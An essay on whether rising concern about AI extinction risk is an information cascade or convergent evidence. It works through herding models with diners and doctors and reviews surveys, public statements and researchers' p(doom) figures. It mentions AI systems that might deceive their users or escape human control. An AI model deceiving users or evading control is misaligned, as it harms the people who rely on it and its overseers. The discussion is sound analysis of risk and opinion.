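# Is the rise of AI risk concern an information cascade or convergent evidence?

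## The growth of AI risk concern and two explanations of it

AI risk concern is the view that advanced artificial intelligence has a non-trivial chance of causing human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity, in which people survive but never regain control of their future. The definition follows a survey question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers answered this question, and Kauk (2026) later put it to AI systems in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. The definition excludes other concerns about AI, such as job losses and the electricity that data centres use. It covers a wide range of estimates, including those of people who put the chance at 3% and people who put it at 80%.

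Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that some people were concerned about AI risk, while others were indifferent or considered it science fiction. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and company heads signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. In March 2026, trade unions and religious groups were among those that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), and in July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). On 8 September, a researcher resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning. Two days later, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that leading figures in the field were backing such warnings. In October, 64% of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing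 too fast (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

### Copying or separate information

Two explanations could account for this growth. People may have copied one another. A few early speakers warned that AI might kill everyone, others repeated the claim because people they respected believed it, and each new supporter made it easier for the next to speak up. Economists call the extreme case, in which people rationally choose the same action regardless of their own information, an information cascade. Alternatively, people may have become concerned independently, each after learning something that suggested danger, in which case their agreement is convergent evidence. Both processes can happen at once, and it would be surprising if either explained all of the growth.

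Individual histories fit one explanation or the other quite well. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped found modern neural-network research and later won a Nobel Prize, had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. MIT Sloan reported that he came to see an "existential threat". He gave his own reasons, which were that the models have far fewer connections than a brain yet hold vastly more knowledge, and that all copies of a model can share what any one copy learns. Some of the concern also arose long before its current advocates became known for it. Müller and Bostrom cite a poll from the early 1970s in which the AI researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the others thought it substantial. Those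 respondents cannot have got the idea from the signatories of 2023, though they may have got it from each other or from novels.

The 2023 statement is harder to assign to either explanation because the signatures would look the same under both. The Center for AI Safety published a short text with many names to make it easier for people to voice concern about the most severe risks. If the signatories had already reached the view privately, the list revealed separate judgements. If some of them, or some readers, adopted the view because of the names, the list helped produce the agreement it appeared to record.

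A belief that spread by copying may still be true. Most people who believe that smoking causes cancer learned it from somebody else, and smoking does cause cancer. Proof of copying removes the number of believers as a reason to accept a claim, but does not affect the other reasons. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of thirty years of theory, notes that watching other people can either pool information efficiently or stop learning altogether. Those who dismissed the danger of AI as science fiction in 2012 may have been copying each other just as much as those who now take it seriously. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recommends reading the arguments on both sides and judging them directly. This is sound advice even for readers who reject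 the book's conclusion, but most outsiders cannot fully follow the technical arguments, so the agreement of informed people is a large part of their evidence.

### What ten diners can teach an onlooker

How large a part depends on where the agreement came from, and a small example shows how much difference this makes. In *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, Banerjee (1992) describes two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, one better than the other. He shows how a hundred diners can all choose the worse restaurant although 99 of them had information favouring the other. The version here needs only ten diners and some vocabulary.

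A private signal is information that one person has and others cannot see directly. Here it is a diner's own reading of the two menus. Suppose each diner has a two-in-three chance of identifying the better restaurant this way, and that diners' errors are independent. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. For a reading that favours A, the likelihood ratio for A being better rather than B is 2/3 ÷ 1/3 = 2.

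Odds restate a probability: 50% is 1:1, and 10% is 1:9. Prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, posterior odds the odds afterwards, and a single multiplication connects them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A diner who starts with odds of 1:1 and reads a menu favouring A therefore moves to 1:1 × 2 = 2:1, or a probability of about 67%. A public signal is anything that everyone can observe, such as two people walking into A. If everyone on the street knows that both people read the menus first, seeing them walk in multiplies the odds on A by 2 × 2 = 4.

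Now an onlooker across the road sees ten people eating in A and nobody in B. If all ten read the menus and chose for themselves, the ratios multiply to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the onlooker can be practically certain that A is better. But if only two people read the menus and chose A, and the other eight followed them without looking, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 1⁸ = 4. Each of the eight contributes a ratio of 1 because they would have followed the first two into B just as readily. An onlooker who began undecided should then be 80% confident in A, however many people followed the first two.

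Philosophers disagree about how general this lesson is. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, criticised "going by the numbers" when experts disagree, partly on the principle that an opinion that merely reflects another adds no weight to it. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agreed that counting experts is often a bad idea but argued that the principle is not always true. Barnett argues that the value of agreement depends on how predictable it was. If an observer could have been certain in advance that two thinkers, or twenty, would agree, their shared belief carries no more weight than one of their beliefs would alone.

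Followers in real life are rarely so predictable. Each of the eight might glance through the window before deciding, and join the pair 90% of the time if A is the better restaurant but only 60% of the time if it is the worse. Each follower who joins then adds a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, and the eight ratios multiply to about 26. So a group that mostly copies, but would sometimes have refused, can still supply a good deal of evidence.

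| Who is eating in A | Combined likelihood ratio | Onlooker who began at 50% | Onlooker who began at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten who read the menus | 1,024 | 99.9% | 99% |
| Two readers, eight who follow blindly | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| Two readers, eight who glance inside first | about 103 | 99% | 92% |

The two-in-three figure is invented, and nobody can supply the real one for AI because human extinction has no track record against which to score an expert's judgement. The same reasoning still applies: each additional expert with separate information multiplies the odds that the claim is true, but an expert who would have agreed regardless does not change them.

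A likelihood ratio can also compare the two explanations. Ten diners who each judge for themselves, and who are each right two times in three, would all choose the same restaurant less than 2% of the time. If only the first two judge for themselves and the other eight copy them, all ten choose the same restaurant whenever the first two agree, which is 5/9 of the time, or 56%. Unanimity is therefore about 32 times more probable under copying, so close agreement on a hard question should make an onlooker a little suspicious that people are copying each other.

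Kauk's experiment is a nearly pure case of many opinions resting on shared sources. In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the extinction-or-disempowerment question. The median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of the models' answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for human researchers who had answered the same question. Kauk does not treat the models' answers as independent judgements, since they probably echo training text that includes published polls of experts, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Anyone who counted the answers as 241 separate opinions would therefore be counting the same human sources many times. The human researchers' answers look more independent because they vary more, but answers would also vary widely if people had hardly thought about the question before.

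### Four populations

Agreement among experts and agreement among the public may have quite different causes, so it helps to distinguish four populations. The large surveys reach published AI researchers, including those who would never speak up in public. Many of these researchers work far from the most advanced systems. Staff of frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, see unreleased systems and internal test results, so they have the richest private signals of any group. But they also share offices and employers, so they can easily absorb one another's opinions.

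Public signatories and leaders are the scientists and company heads whose names appear on statements and in headlines. Their statements are public signals for everyone else, and they have reputations, and in some cases share prices, to consider when making them. The general public has the least private information about frontier systems. People can judge the chatbot on their own phone, but nearly everything they know about loss of control comes from news and conversation. It would therefore be unsurprising if they relied heavily on public signals, and more surprising if laboratory scientists did.

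Some people belong to more than one group. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier* alongside the company's staff, and Hinton is both a published researcher and a public figure.

Estimates of AI risk vary widely depending on who is asked. Müller and Bostrom asked respondents how likely human-level AI was to turn out to be an existential catastrophe. The average answer was 8% among highly cited AI authors and 24% among people attending conferences on artificial general intelligence that the two had organised or hosted. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median attendee at a Harvard event gave a figure in the 40–60% range beforehand, compared with a median of 5% in the 2023 survey of researchers. The attendees had chosen to come and hear about AI risk, so they were not a random sample of any population.

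### Three measures of concern

The word "concern" covers three sorts of observation: a stated probability, a yes-or-no act such as signing, and behaviour.

A stated probability, which people in the field call p(doom), carries the most detail, since it can rise or fall by a few points as evidence arrives. But it is also imprecise. When DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was asked in 2011 for the chance of human extinction from badly built AI, he answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Inside a laboratory, a figure of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. The numbers may also describe different events. In 2023 the safety researcher Paul Christiano gave 20% for most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI, and 46% for humanity having somehow irreversibly spoiled its future in that time. An estimate can also already reflect other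 people's opinions. Axios gives Hinton's estimate as 10–20%, while *But experts don’t all agree about the risks!* puts his "independent personal assessment" above 50%. The independent figure is the useful one for an outsider trying to count separate pieces of information, but people seldom quote it.

Signing a statement reduces all of this to a yes or no. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, another supplement to the same book, collects remarks by people who signed the 2023 statement. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, put the risk at around 20%; the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put it at 70%; and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, put it above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. The quotations were chosen to support the book's case, so they don't show what the average signatory believes, but they do show that people with very different beliefs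 signed the same statement. People can also sign because of a belief about something other than extinction. *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI research. It warns of systems beyond human understanding or control but never mentions extinction. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it because it "helps establish common knowledge" about a possible need for coordination, a reason that requires no private signal about extinction.

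People tend to trust behaviour more than a signature because it requires a greater sacrifice. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, had spent three years training models there and at its rival OpenAI, and gave up a job to make the accusation. But behaviour also needs interpreting. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, yet was still working there. Some readers will conclude that Hubinger cannot really mean it, and others that somebody who does mean it might well stay and work on the problem.

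The share of AI researchers who appear concerned about existential risk can depend heavily on how they are asked. In a 2022 survey of 738 researchers from two academic AI conferences, 48% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that when a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most, only 3% named existential risk. These results are compatible, because a researcher may give a 10% chance when asked for a number but never raise the subject unprompted.

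Recent polls often measure attitudes related to AI risk concern rather than the concern itself. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, which is a policy preference. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* comes closer, reporting that a majority of Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though harm need not mean extinction. In the October poll, about 8 in 10 American adults thought it extremely or very important that their government keep AI under human control. But Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed for their report on that poll, worried mainly that self-driving trucks would run on Interstate 35 day and night and leave drivers without jobs.

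## How an information cascade forms and why it is fragile

Three papers from 1992 showed that careful people can end up acting like the eight diners who followed two strangers into restaurant A without reading a menu. Even if every diner read both menus, wanted only a good dinner and reasoned without mistakes, most of them might still disregard what they had read and follow the people in front.

*Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades* (Welch, 1992) applies the idea to investors who can see whether earlier investors bought a company's newly issued shares. In this model, share offerings succeed or fail quickly, and a seller may set a low price just to avoid a run of refusals. Banerjee's two-restaurant example introduces a more abstract problem, in which people search for one correct option among infinitely many. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*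 (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) presents the version that is easiest to calculate with.

### Ann, Bob and Carol

Suppose that doctors decide one after another whether to adopt a new operation. At the outset, the operation is equally likely to be worthwhile or worthless. A doctor who adopts it gains 1/2 if it is worthwhile and loses 1/2 if it is worthless, so she should adopt it whenever she thinks it more likely than not to be worthwhile. Each doctor can see what every earlier doctor chose, and she also has a private signal, either favourable or unfavourable, such as how a few of her own patients recovered.

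Each doctor's signal is correct with probability p, which is between 1/2 and 1 and the same for every doctor. A correct signal is favourable if the operation is worthwhile and unfavourable if it is worthless. One doctor's errors are independent of another's. A doctor who thinks the operation is equally likely to be worthwhile or worthless decides by tossing a coin.

Peres, Rácz and colleagues (2017), in *How fragile are information cascades?*, describe a classroom version of this problem. An urn holds mostly blue or mostly yellow balls. Each student draws a ball, puts it back without showing it to the class, and announces a guess about the majority colour. If seven balls out of ten have the majority colour, p is 0.7, and the calculations below use that value unless otherwise stated. A favourable signal then multiplies the odds that the operation is worthwhile by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.33,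 and an unfavourable signal multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43.

Ann decides first. She has only her own signal, so she adopts if it is favourable and rejects if it is not. Everyone who sees her choice therefore knows her signal.

If Ann adopts, Bob, who decides next, also adopts if his signal is favourable. If his signal is unfavourable, it cancels Ann's, and he tosses a coin. So Bob adopts with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85 if the operation is worthwhile, and with probability 0.3 + 0.7/2 = 0.65 if it is worthless. The likelihood ratio of his adoption is 0.85 ÷ 0.65, or about 1.31. This is much weaker than Ann's 2.33, because nobody can tell whether Bob had a favourable signal or tossed a coin.

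Carol has now seen two adoptions. Before she considers her own signal, the odds that the operation is worthwhile are 2.33 × 1.31, or about 3.05 to 1. A favourable signal would raise those odds, and an unfavourable one would reduce them only to about 1.31 to 1, a probability of 57%, so she would adopt either way. The same is true for any signal accuracy p above 1/2, because Carol's probability that the operation is worthwhile after two adoptions and an unfavourable signal is (p + 1)/3, which is also above 1/2.

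Carol therefore adopts regardless of her signal, so no one can infer her signal from her choice. Dan, the fourth doctor, knows this, so he starts from the same odds of 3.05 to 1. His signal is no more accurate than hers, so he also adopts regardless of it, as does everyone after him. Like the choices of the diners who followed blindly, each of these doctors' choices has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a thousand more adopters would leave the odds at 3.05 to 1.

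Bikhchandani and colleagues define an information cascade as a situation in which "an individual's action does not depend on his private information signal". Carol and everyone behind her are in one. A herd is a run of people who all act alike from some point on, whether or not they still use their own information. If ten doctors each judge only by their own patients and all happen to get favourable results, they form a herd without a cascade. An observer can see a herd directly, but recognising a cascade is much harder because it requires knowing what people would have done if their private signals had been the opposite.

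If Ann and Bob make different choices, everyone can infer that their signals were opposite and cancel out. Carol is then in Ann's position and Dan in Bob's, and the process starts again. The chance that a pair disagrees is p(1 − p), or 21%, so five pairs in a row disagree about once in 2,500 times. On average, about two and a half doctors make informative choices before a cascade begins.

The cascade may well be wrong. If the operation is worthwhile, a pair of doctors starting from even odds both adopt with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595, and both reject with probability 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.195. The probability that a cascade is correct is therefore 0.595 ÷ (0.595 + 0.195), or about 0.753. The general formula is

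probability of a correct cascade = p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

This is equivalent to odds of 3.05 to 1. A doctor who ignored colleagues would have been right 70% of the time, so the whole crowd was about five percentage points more accurate than one doctor judging alone.

### If the doctors could see one another's signals

The doctors have plenty of information between them, but most of it never reaches anyone else. Suppose Ann and Bob had favourable results from their own patients and everybody after them has unfavourable ones. When only choices are visible, every doctor adopts. If the doctors also publish their results, Carol still adopts, because there are two favourable results against one, but her unfavourable result is now on record. Dan then finds two results on each side and tosses a coin. The fifth doctor finds three unfavourable results against two favourable and rejects.

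The gap widens with every doctor who joins the line. For p = 0.7, these are the chances that a doctor in a given position makes the right choice:

| Position in the line | Only earlier choices visible | Earlier signals also visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3rd | 74.2% | 78.4% |
| 5th | 75.1% | 83.7% |
| 11th | 75.3% | 92.2% |
| 21st | 75.3% | 97.4% |

If doctors can see the signals of those before them, the chance of a right choice approaches certainty as the line grows, but if they can see only choices, it almost stops rising by the fifth doctor. In their review of the theory, Bikhchandani and colleagues find that people who watch one another's choices always get less than half of the possible improvement over individual judgement. At p = 0.7, accuracy rises by 5.3 points out of a possible 30, or about 18%.

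The loss occurs although no doctor behaves foolishly. Carol makes the best choice for herself and her patients, but because she would adopt whatever her own evidence showed, Dan can't infer that evidence from her choice. Banerjee called this harm to others a "herd externality". He showed that people who don't yet know their places in the line might all agree to stop the first few from seeing one another's choices. Those few would probably do slightly worse, but everyone behind them could learn from several independent judgements.

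Each of the thousand followers still knows how her own patients fared. A researcher who persuaded them to report those results separately from their decisions could recover nearly all the information the cascade suppressed.

### One contrary signal

In this model, a cascade can break easily even after a long line of people have adopted. The review by Bikhchandani and colleagues defines a cascade as fragile if publishing one extra signal, of the same kind and accuracy as each individual's private signal, would have some chance of making the next person's choice depend on her own signal again. One more person's worth of public information could then change what she does.

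Suppose a thousand doctors have followed Ann and Bob, and a medical journal then publishes an unfavourable result with an accuracy of 0.7. Everyone can read it, so the odds that the operation is worthwhile fall from 3.05:1 to about 1.31:1. If the next doctor's own signal is favourable, the odds return to 3.05:1 and she adopts the operation. If her signal is unfavourable, the odds fall to about 0.56:1, a probability of 36%, and she rejects it. She is the first doctor since Bob to use her own information, and there is about a 47% chance that she will reject the operation.

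If she rejects, everyone can infer that her signal was unfavourable. Another unfavourable signal for the doctor after her would bring the odds down to 0.24 to 1 and start a cascade of rejection. Starting from the journal's announcement, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that the next two doctors both receive unfavourable signals and the whole profession switches to rejection. The thousand earlier adoptions would not prevent this, because they added nothing to the odds.

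A public signal can break the cascade even if it is less accurate than a private one. Any unfavourable announcement with an accuracy above about 57% would have made the next doctor use her own signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that the new information only has to offset the choice of the last person before the cascade began, even if millions have imitated that person since. They contrast this with behaviour that people maintain through punishment or a taste for conformity, which becomes harder to change as more people adopt it.

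The definition requires only some chance of a break because the extra signal might agree with the crowd. In the example, a new signal of accuracy 0.7 would be unfavourable about 40% of the time. A favourable one would raise the odds to 7.1 to 1. One unfavourable announcement after that would bring them back to 3.05 to 1, so the cascade would continue and would no longer be fragile by the formal definition. Confirming public evidence makes a cascade sturdier, but additional followers do not. If an opinion survives several contrary announcements, it probably rests on more than the choices of two early speakers, or something other than information is sustaining it.

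A wrong cascade is also unlikely to last if independent public evidence keeps arriving, even in small amounts. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the outcome for a line of 1,000 people with private signals of accuracy 0.75. Without any public signals, the line ends in the correct cascade with probability 0.81. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 0.86, and an average of ten raises it to 0.98.

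People can also abandon a cascade because they suspect that circumstances have changed. In another of the 1992 examples, signals are 90% accurate, and after a hundred people have chosen, there is a 10% chance that the right choice is redrawn at random. A new draw gives the same answer half the time, so the right choice changes with a probability of only 5%. Yet the crowd reverses its behaviour with a probability of more than 9%, because nobody was very sure that the old cascade was right and a little extra doubt is enough to make people follow their own signals again. The 1992 paper suggests that some fads end this way.

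Real cases are harder to interpret. In one New Mexico village, the share of 84 growers who planted a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949. The new corn yielded three times as much as the old, but the villagers decided that it tasted worse. Bikhchandani and colleagues offer this as a possible cascade that reversed. But the taste of a daily food is important information, so growers who had judged the corn entirely for themselves might have given it up just as fast.

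### Order and luck

Suppose two of the first four doctors receive favourable signals and the other two receive unfavourable ones. Together, these signals give no reason to adopt or reject the operation. But if the favourable signals come first, Ann and Bob adopt it and so does everyone else, whereas if the unfavourable ones come first, everyone rejects it. The outcome depends on the order in which information arrives as well as on its content, which economists call path dependence.

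Ann has far more influence than the quality of her evidence justifies. The crowd ends up right about 96% of the time if her signal is right, but if it is wrong, the crowd ends up wrong about 74% of the time, however many doctors follow and however good their combined evidence is. In 54% of wrong cascades, the second member of the pair that started the cascade had a correct signal, but it cancelled the first member's mistaken one, and a coin toss then led to the wrong choice.

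Several separate groups facing the same question could therefore each become unanimous and still disagree with one another. Tonsillectomy may be an example. For decades surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children, in most cases unnecessarily, although no controlled study supported the practice. In England in 1938, the operation was half as common as the national average in some regions and three times as common in others, and only differences in medical opinion seemed to explain the variation. Bikhchandani and colleagues would expect this pattern if a few early surgeons had settled each region's practice. But much the same pattern would have appeared if surgeons had simply learned the habit from the same local teachers, so the regional differences are consistent with cascades but don't demonstrate them.

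Path dependence also limits what anyone can learn from the history of a single crowd. If everyone adopted an operation because two patients recovered in the first week, a historian may still look for some deeper reason why it suited the times.

### A slightly better-informed leader

So far, every doctor's signal has been equally accurate. The results change sharply if Ann's signal is even slightly more accurate than everyone else's and the other doctors know it. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this the fashion leader case.

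Suppose Ann's accuracy is 71% while everyone else's remains 70%. When she adopts, the odds become 0.71 ÷ 0.29, or about 2.45 to 1. An unfavourable signal would lower Bob's odds only to 1.05 to 1, still just above even, so he follows Ann whatever he observes in his own patients. The cascade starts one person earlier and contains only Ann's information. Everyone in the line is now right 71% of the time, compared with about 75% when Ann's accuracy was also 70%.

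If Ann's accuracy is 69% instead, Bob's unfavourable signal lowers the odds to 0.95 to 1, so he follows his signal rather than her choice. His choice then reveals his signal, and the cascade that eventually forms is right about 80% of the time. Raising Ann's accuracy from 69% to 71% therefore makes the crowd's judgement nine percentage points less accurate. A public announcement slightly more accurate than a private signal has the same effect if it arrives before anyone has chosen, which is why early, sketchy medical news can do more harm than good.

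Some institutions have rules about who speaks first because the order matters. The review by Bikhchandani and colleagues mentions that, according to the Talmud, judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, and that US Navy courts do something similar today. Voting first makes junior judges reveal what they think. Without such a rule, the people with the best information may well speak first, since they have the least to gain from waiting to see what others do.

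A single well-informed latecomer can break a cascade. In the original cascade, where the odds are 3.05 to 1, any doctor whose signal is more than about 75% accurate will act on it. If a doctor known to be 80% accurate rejects the operation, the odds drop to about 0.76 to 1, and the next doctor goes back to using her own signal.

Few physicists can carefully examine the evidence for every major theory, so they accept many theories because others do. Bikhchandani and colleagues therefore expect a scientific theory's success to depend partly on the reputation of its first supporters.

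Suppose that a prize-winning scientist is the first to say publicly whether a new kind of AI system is dangerous, and that 200 colleagues then answer yes or no in turn. Each colleague has private evidence that is 70% accurate, and all of them believe the prize-winner's is 80% accurate. If the prize-winner says yes, the odds of danger are 4 to 1. A colleague whose own evidence suggests safety still arrives at odds of 1.7 to 1, and so says yes. All 201 scientists agree, but an onlooker who began undecided should be only 80% confident of the danger, the same as after hearing just the prize-winner. If one colleague had said yes first and the prize-winner had then agreed, the odds would have been 9.3 to 1, or 90%.

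The colleagues may also overrate the prize-winner, who perhaps earned the prize for work on a different subject. If the prize-winner's evidence is only 60% accurate, all 201 scientists will be right 60% of the time, less often than if each colleague had relied on private evidence. The numbers are invented, and real scientists are unlikely to defer this much, because they ask the prize-winner for reasons and some of them know more about the system than the prize-winner does.

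### The model's assumptions

The doctors' behaviour follows from a handful of assumptions, and real opinion about AI may depart from any of them:

1. People choose one at a time, in a fixed order that everyone knows. Nobody can wait, and nobody can choose again later.
2. Everyone sees all the earlier choices and nothing else. They do not see private signals, hear reasons or find out how earlier choices turned out.
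3. There are only two possible choices, so people cannot show how confident they are. Inside the cascade, a doctor with a favourable signal is 88% sure that the operation is worthwhile and a doctor with an unfavourable one is 57% sure, but both simply adopt.
4. Each person receives one private signal, free of charge, and people's errors are independent.
5. The signals are equally accurate, everyone knows how accurate they are, and none is strong enough to settle the question alone. The fashion-leader example relaxes only the equality.
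6. Everyone gains the same amount from the right choice, and nobody gains or loses by agreeing with other people.
7. The truth stays the same while people are choosing, except in the example about fads.
8. Everyone reasons correctly about probabilities and knows that everyone else does too.
9. People who are exactly undecided toss a coin.

Some of these assumptions matter less than they seem to. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that people need not choose strictly one at a time, as long as enough of them choose after seeing others. People also don't need to remember the whole history. A doctor who knows only how many more colleagues have adopted than rejected knows enough, because a lead of two for either side starts a cascade. Later models relax most of the other assumptions, and some give quite different results.

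The coin toss affects the numbers but not the basic result. Peres and colleagues assume instead that an undecided person follows her own signal. Bob's choice then always reveals his signal, so two adoptions bring the odds to 5.4 to 1 and a cascade is correct about 84% of the time. Carol still ignores her own signal. One unfavourable public signal can break the cascade, because if the next doctor's own signal is also unfavourable, she is undecided and follows it by rejecting.

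## What later models and laboratory experiments changed

Carol adopts the operation whether her own patients did well or badly. Because she can only adopt or reject it, later doctors can't tell how her patients did. Suppose the doctors published probabilities instead. If Ann and Bob both had favourable results, Carol would publish 93% after a favourable result of her own and 70% after an unfavourable one. Readers could work out her result from her figure, and no cascade would start.

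Economists have relaxed this assumption and most of the others since 1992. Some changes make copying less harmful and some make it more harmful, but most alter what an onlooker should expect a copying crowd to look like.

### Signatures and stated probabilities

Lee showed in 1993 that wrong cascades arise when people choose from a list of separate options. Ali added in 2018 that a continuous range of options prevents them only if people's choices are responsive, meaning that any change in a person's evidence would change their choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues review both results. If the doctors published probabilities, these would be as informative as their signals, so accuracy would keep rising along the line instead of levelling off.

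Signing a statement about AI is a yes-or-no choice, while a p(doom) can take almost any value. The same people could therefore form a cascade when deciding whether to sign and still reveal their own evidence when they state a probability. People who signed the 2023 statement, for instance, had very different estimates of the risk, which their signatures did not show. To learn how much separate information a group holds, it is better to ask its members for their estimates before counting signatures.

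Numerical estimates reveal less of people's evidence if everyone rounds them. In one of the review's examples, people report how likely a claim is to be true, and their penalty is the square of the distance between their report and the truth (0 or 1). Each person has evidence that is 70% accurate. If only 0 and 1 are permitted, the first person follows her evidence and expects a penalty of 0.3. If 1/2 is also permitted, the penalty for that answer is always 0.25, so she chooses it whatever her evidence shows. The next person learns nothing from her answer and also chooses 1/2, as does everyone after that.

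With five permitted answers (0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1), people's answers reveal their evidence again. The crowd settles on the wrong extreme about 3% of the time, compared with 16% when there are two answers and undecided people follow their own evidence. But if the evidence is only 51% accurate, 49 evenly spaced answers work no better than three. A hundred people with weak evidence about AI could therefore all say "10%" without learning much about one another's evidence.

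A stated probability also reveals private evidence only if the person gathered some. Suppose checking her own patients' records takes each doctor a little time. Once Ann has chosen, Bob has no reason to check, because an unfavourable result would at most leave him undecided. He copies Ann, and so does everyone after him. When people can give continuous answers, such as probabilities, they gather evidence for longer, but they still stop once the crowd's estimate is so good that improving it isn't worth the effort. An AI researcher who would need a month to examine the arguments about extinction might reasonably repeat the median from the last survey.

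### A dissenter with strong evidence

In the 1992 example, every doctor's evidence is equally weak. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) lets the strength of the evidence vary from person to person. In its model, a crowd eventually reaches the right answer if there is no limit to how strong one person's private evidence might be, but may stay wrong forever if there is a limit.

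To see why, let s be the probability a doctor would assign, on her own evidence alone, to the operation being worthwhile. The probability density of s is 2s if the operation is worthwhile, which makes high values more common, and 2(1 − s) if it is worthless, which makes low values more common. Evidence of any strength is possible, but very strong evidence is rare.

Now suppose the crowd's choices have brought the odds that the operation is worthwhile to 19 to 1, or 95%. The next doctor rejects it only if her own evidence, taken alone, puts that chance below 5%. That happens with probability 9.75% if the operation is worthless and 0.25% if it is worthwhile. If she adopts it, the odds rise by a factor of 0.9975 ÷ 0.9025, or about 1.1. If she rejects it, they fall by a factor of 39, to about 0.49 to 1, or 33%, however many people adopted it before her.

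Before she appears, everyone adopts, so this crowd looks exactly like a cascade. It is a herd rather than a cascade because each person would have acted differently on strong enough evidence. Each adoption therefore adds a little information, and a rare dissent adds far more. Callander and Hörner showed in 2009 that an onlooker should sometimes side with a minority even without knowing who chose first. If two diners chose one restaurant and a third chose the other, the third may be a local who saw where the tourists went and knew better.

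Smith and Sørensen's result is less reassuring about AI than it may seem, because the wait for a strong enough dissenter can be very long, and in some versions of the model the average wait is infinite. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no observation can show whether decisive private evidence is extremely rare or doesn't exist. A laboratory employee may have nearly conclusive evidence that a particular system deceives its users, but it is harder to imagine a private observation that would leave somebody 99% sure whether future systems will kill everyone.

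Smith and Sørensen found that when people want different things, learning can stop while the crowd is still divided, with some people with each preference choosing each option indefinitely. A lasting split over AI policy is therefore poor evidence that everyone is still thinking independently.

### Counting followers as witnesses

The people in these earlier models understand that others may be copying. Eyster and Rabin (2010) modelled people who ignore this and treat every earlier choice as if it reflected only that chooser's private evidence. If a hundred diners walk into restaurant A one after another, such a person counts a hundred pieces of private evidence in its favour, while a careful observer would count two.

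The mistake compounds as more people make it. Suppose people publish exact probabilities, which would prevent a cascade among careful reasoners. Ann publishes hers, and Bob publishes one that combines her evidence with his. Carol treats the two figures as separate and so counts Ann's evidence twice. Dan makes the same mistake and counts it four times, once from Ann, once from Bob and twice from Carol. If this continues, the tenth person counts Ann's evidence 256 times, which gives it as much weight as the evidence of the other nine people combined, including the tenth person's own.

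Eyster and Rabin simulated this with the same distribution of evidence as in the strong dissenter example. About 11% of the naive crowds became certain of the wrong answer. Among careful reasoners in the same setting, the tenth person was at least 95% sure of the wrong answer in only 0.2% of runs. In *E-comment on “Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings”*, Sánchez Peña (2026) found a gap in the proof that naive beliefs always end in certainty and fixed it without changing the result.

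For people who reason correctly, Eyster and Rabin derived a general limit on confident error. If two answers are equally likely at the start, the probability that a person comes to hold the wrong one with confidence q or more is at most

(1 − q) / q

For q = 0.99 this is 1/99, or about 1%. A rational cascade can easily be wrong, but its members know that they might well be wrong. If many people are both very confident and wrong, some other process must have caused it, and naive counting is an obvious candidate.

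Naive counting also removes the fragility of cascades in the 1992 model. After nine doctors have adopted the operation, a careful tenth doctor puts the odds in its favour at 3.05 to 1, and one unfavourable result in a medical journal can make her use her own evidence. A naive tenth doctor believes she has seen nine favourable results and puts the odds at about 2,050 to 1. The journal would have to publish eight unfavourable results before her own evidence could affect her decision, or 99 after a hundred adoptions. The herd becomes harder to break as it grows, even though adoptions after the second add no new information about the operation.

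In Eyster and Rabin's model, naive people do not double-count evidence that they know everybody has seen. If a company releases an alarming AI system and ten experts react to it, a naive observer who has used the system understands that all ten were reacting to the same thing. But naive people can double-count private evidence that passes from person to person, such as a rumour about an unreleased model.

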